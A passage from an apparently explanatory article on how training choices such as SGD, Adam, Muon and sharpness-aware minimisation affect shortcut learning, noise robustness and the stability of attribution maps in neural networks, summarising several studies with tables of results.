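| CelebA (photographs) | 93.7 | 94.1 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments (text) | 73.0 | 83.7 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

On the photographs, the differences between the optimisers are smaller than the variation between runs. The gap on CivilComments is large, but the SGD networks were also much less accurate overall. The researchers tried only one learning rate for SGD on the text datasets and two for Adam, so the SGD networks may have been poorly trained. MultiNLI provides the best evidence of the four datasets, because average accuracy differed by less than two points and worst-group accuracy by almost 13.

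### Muon and the strength of the shortcut

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, ran a similar experiment with a different result. They added one bright pixel to each image of a digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so that either the pixel or the digit's shape was enough to identify it. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network trained with SGD more often predicted the digit shown, while the one trained with Muon more often predicted the digit indicated by the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD.

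During training, the researchers tested each network on images without the pixel and recorded its highest accuracy. By this measure, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. But choosing the best moment in training this way requires images without the shortcut, which someone who doesn't know about the shortcut won't have.

Their explanation comes from two-layer networks without ReLUs. Such a network learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs, and each pattern has a strength s. Starting from very small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns one at a time, in a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same rate and finishes each in a time proportional to √s. For patterns with strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes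 half as long.

If the digit is the stronger pattern, SGD learns it first and is slow to pick up the pixel, while Muon learns both. If the pixel is stronger, SGD learns that shortcut first. This would also explain why SGD did worse with the coloured patch, if the patch was the stronger pattern there.

The researchers also trained small transformers to continue number sequences that advance by a fixed step. The SGD network could continue sequences with a step that wasn't in its training data, but the Muon network couldn't. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, or added layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, which most language models have.

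### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, changes where an optimiser measures the gradient. It first moves the weights w a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

w̃ = w + ρ·∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

It then takes the gradient at w̃ and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) compared SAM with SGD on data with an easy and a hard feature. They tuned both methods and trained four runs of each. To measure how well a network had learned a feature, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise the feature from the network's last layer. On CelebA, the probe's error for the harder feature fell from 20.9% with SGD to 15.1% with SAM. On Waterbirds it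 fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs.

Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to two effects. SAM gives the training examples more equal influence, and it slows the learning of features the network already represents well, which gives the network more opportunity to learn the others. But a probe measures what information a network holds, while an attribution measures what its output depends on. A network may represent the background accurately and ignore it when classifying the bird, so the two measures can differ without either being wrong.

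Theory also gives reasons not to expect a simple rule. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied simple networks in which each feature has its own chain of weights, one per layer. When a two-layer network of this kind is trained on a single example with feature values 1 and 2, gradient descent ends up relying on the larger feature. With a variant of SAM that shifts every weight by the same amount, ρ, the outcome depends on the starting weights. A feature fades if its weights start below ρ and grows if they start above it.

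With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.2 for the smaller feature and 0.8 for the larger one, the network ends up using only the smaller feature. If both weights start at 1.2, it ends up using the larger feature, whose weight grows faster. Under standard SAM, the network can rely on the smaller feature early in training and shift to the larger one later, so a comparison after 10 epochs could give the opposite result to one after 100. With only one layer, both variants end up with the same result as gradient descent.

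### Sensitivity to noise

Adam had the advantage with the coloured patch, but networks trained with SGD can be more robust to other changes. In *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2024) trained image classifiers with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, an older method that also gives each weight its own step size. Accuracy on ordinary test images was similar. When the researchers added random noise or small adversarial changes, the SGD networks were more accurate on all seven datasets, by 3.5 to 16.4 percentage points compared with Adam.

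Ma and colleagues attribute this to parts of the images that carry almost no information about the class, such as very fine detail. A network's response to these parts barely affects the training loss, so networks trained with different optimisers can respond to them differently. In a linear model that fits the data perfectly, the largest error that a small change to the input can cause grows with the squared length of the weight vector. For deep networks, the researchers computed an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the input, and this limit was lowest for SGD on every dataset.

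Larger weights can also make attributions less stable. For a single unit f(x) = H(w·x) with a smooth activation function H, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that moving the input from x to x′ changes the gradient map by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Doubling the weights quadruples this limit, so gradient maps may be less stable for networks trained with Adam than for those trained with SGD.

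### Why the results don't rank the optimisers

Networks trained with Adam relied less on a coloured patch and more on a faint pixel than those trained with SGD, and they were less robust to noise. These results are compatible because they concern different data and different kinds of change. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that no single optimiser is always best when a shortcut is present, since the outcome also depends on the shortcut's strength.

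Using more features is not always better. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that a preference for simple features can help a network on new data that resembles its training data. SGD's preference might be an advantage for a hospital that will use a classifier on images from the scanner that produced the training images. If the hospital will change scanners, the developers need to know which shortcuts the old one created, and can test networks from both optimisers with those shortcuts removed.

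### Other training choices

Attributions can change a great deal even when the optimiser stays the same. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks in three ways with otherwise identical settings. They used ordinary training, adversarial training on images altered slightly to raise the loss, and adversarial training with a filter that blurs the output of an early layer.

They compared the maps on 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are, from 0 if every pixel has the same score to nearly 1 if a few pixels have almost all of it. Output instability measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the logits. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

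| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Gini index, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Output instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

Adversarial training made the maps much more concentrated but less stable by this measure. Blurring recovered over half of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST, but almost none on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the Gini index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. The size of the effect therefore depends on the data and on the strength of the adversarial changes.

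The study didn't vary the optimiser, so it can't show which choice matters more. A researcher can find out by adding a third group of runs. In the invented example, she could train five more networks with SGD and a different form of data augmentation. If their overlap with the original SGD runs were 0.40, changing the augmentation would have altered the explanations more than changing the optimiser, where the overlap was 0.55.
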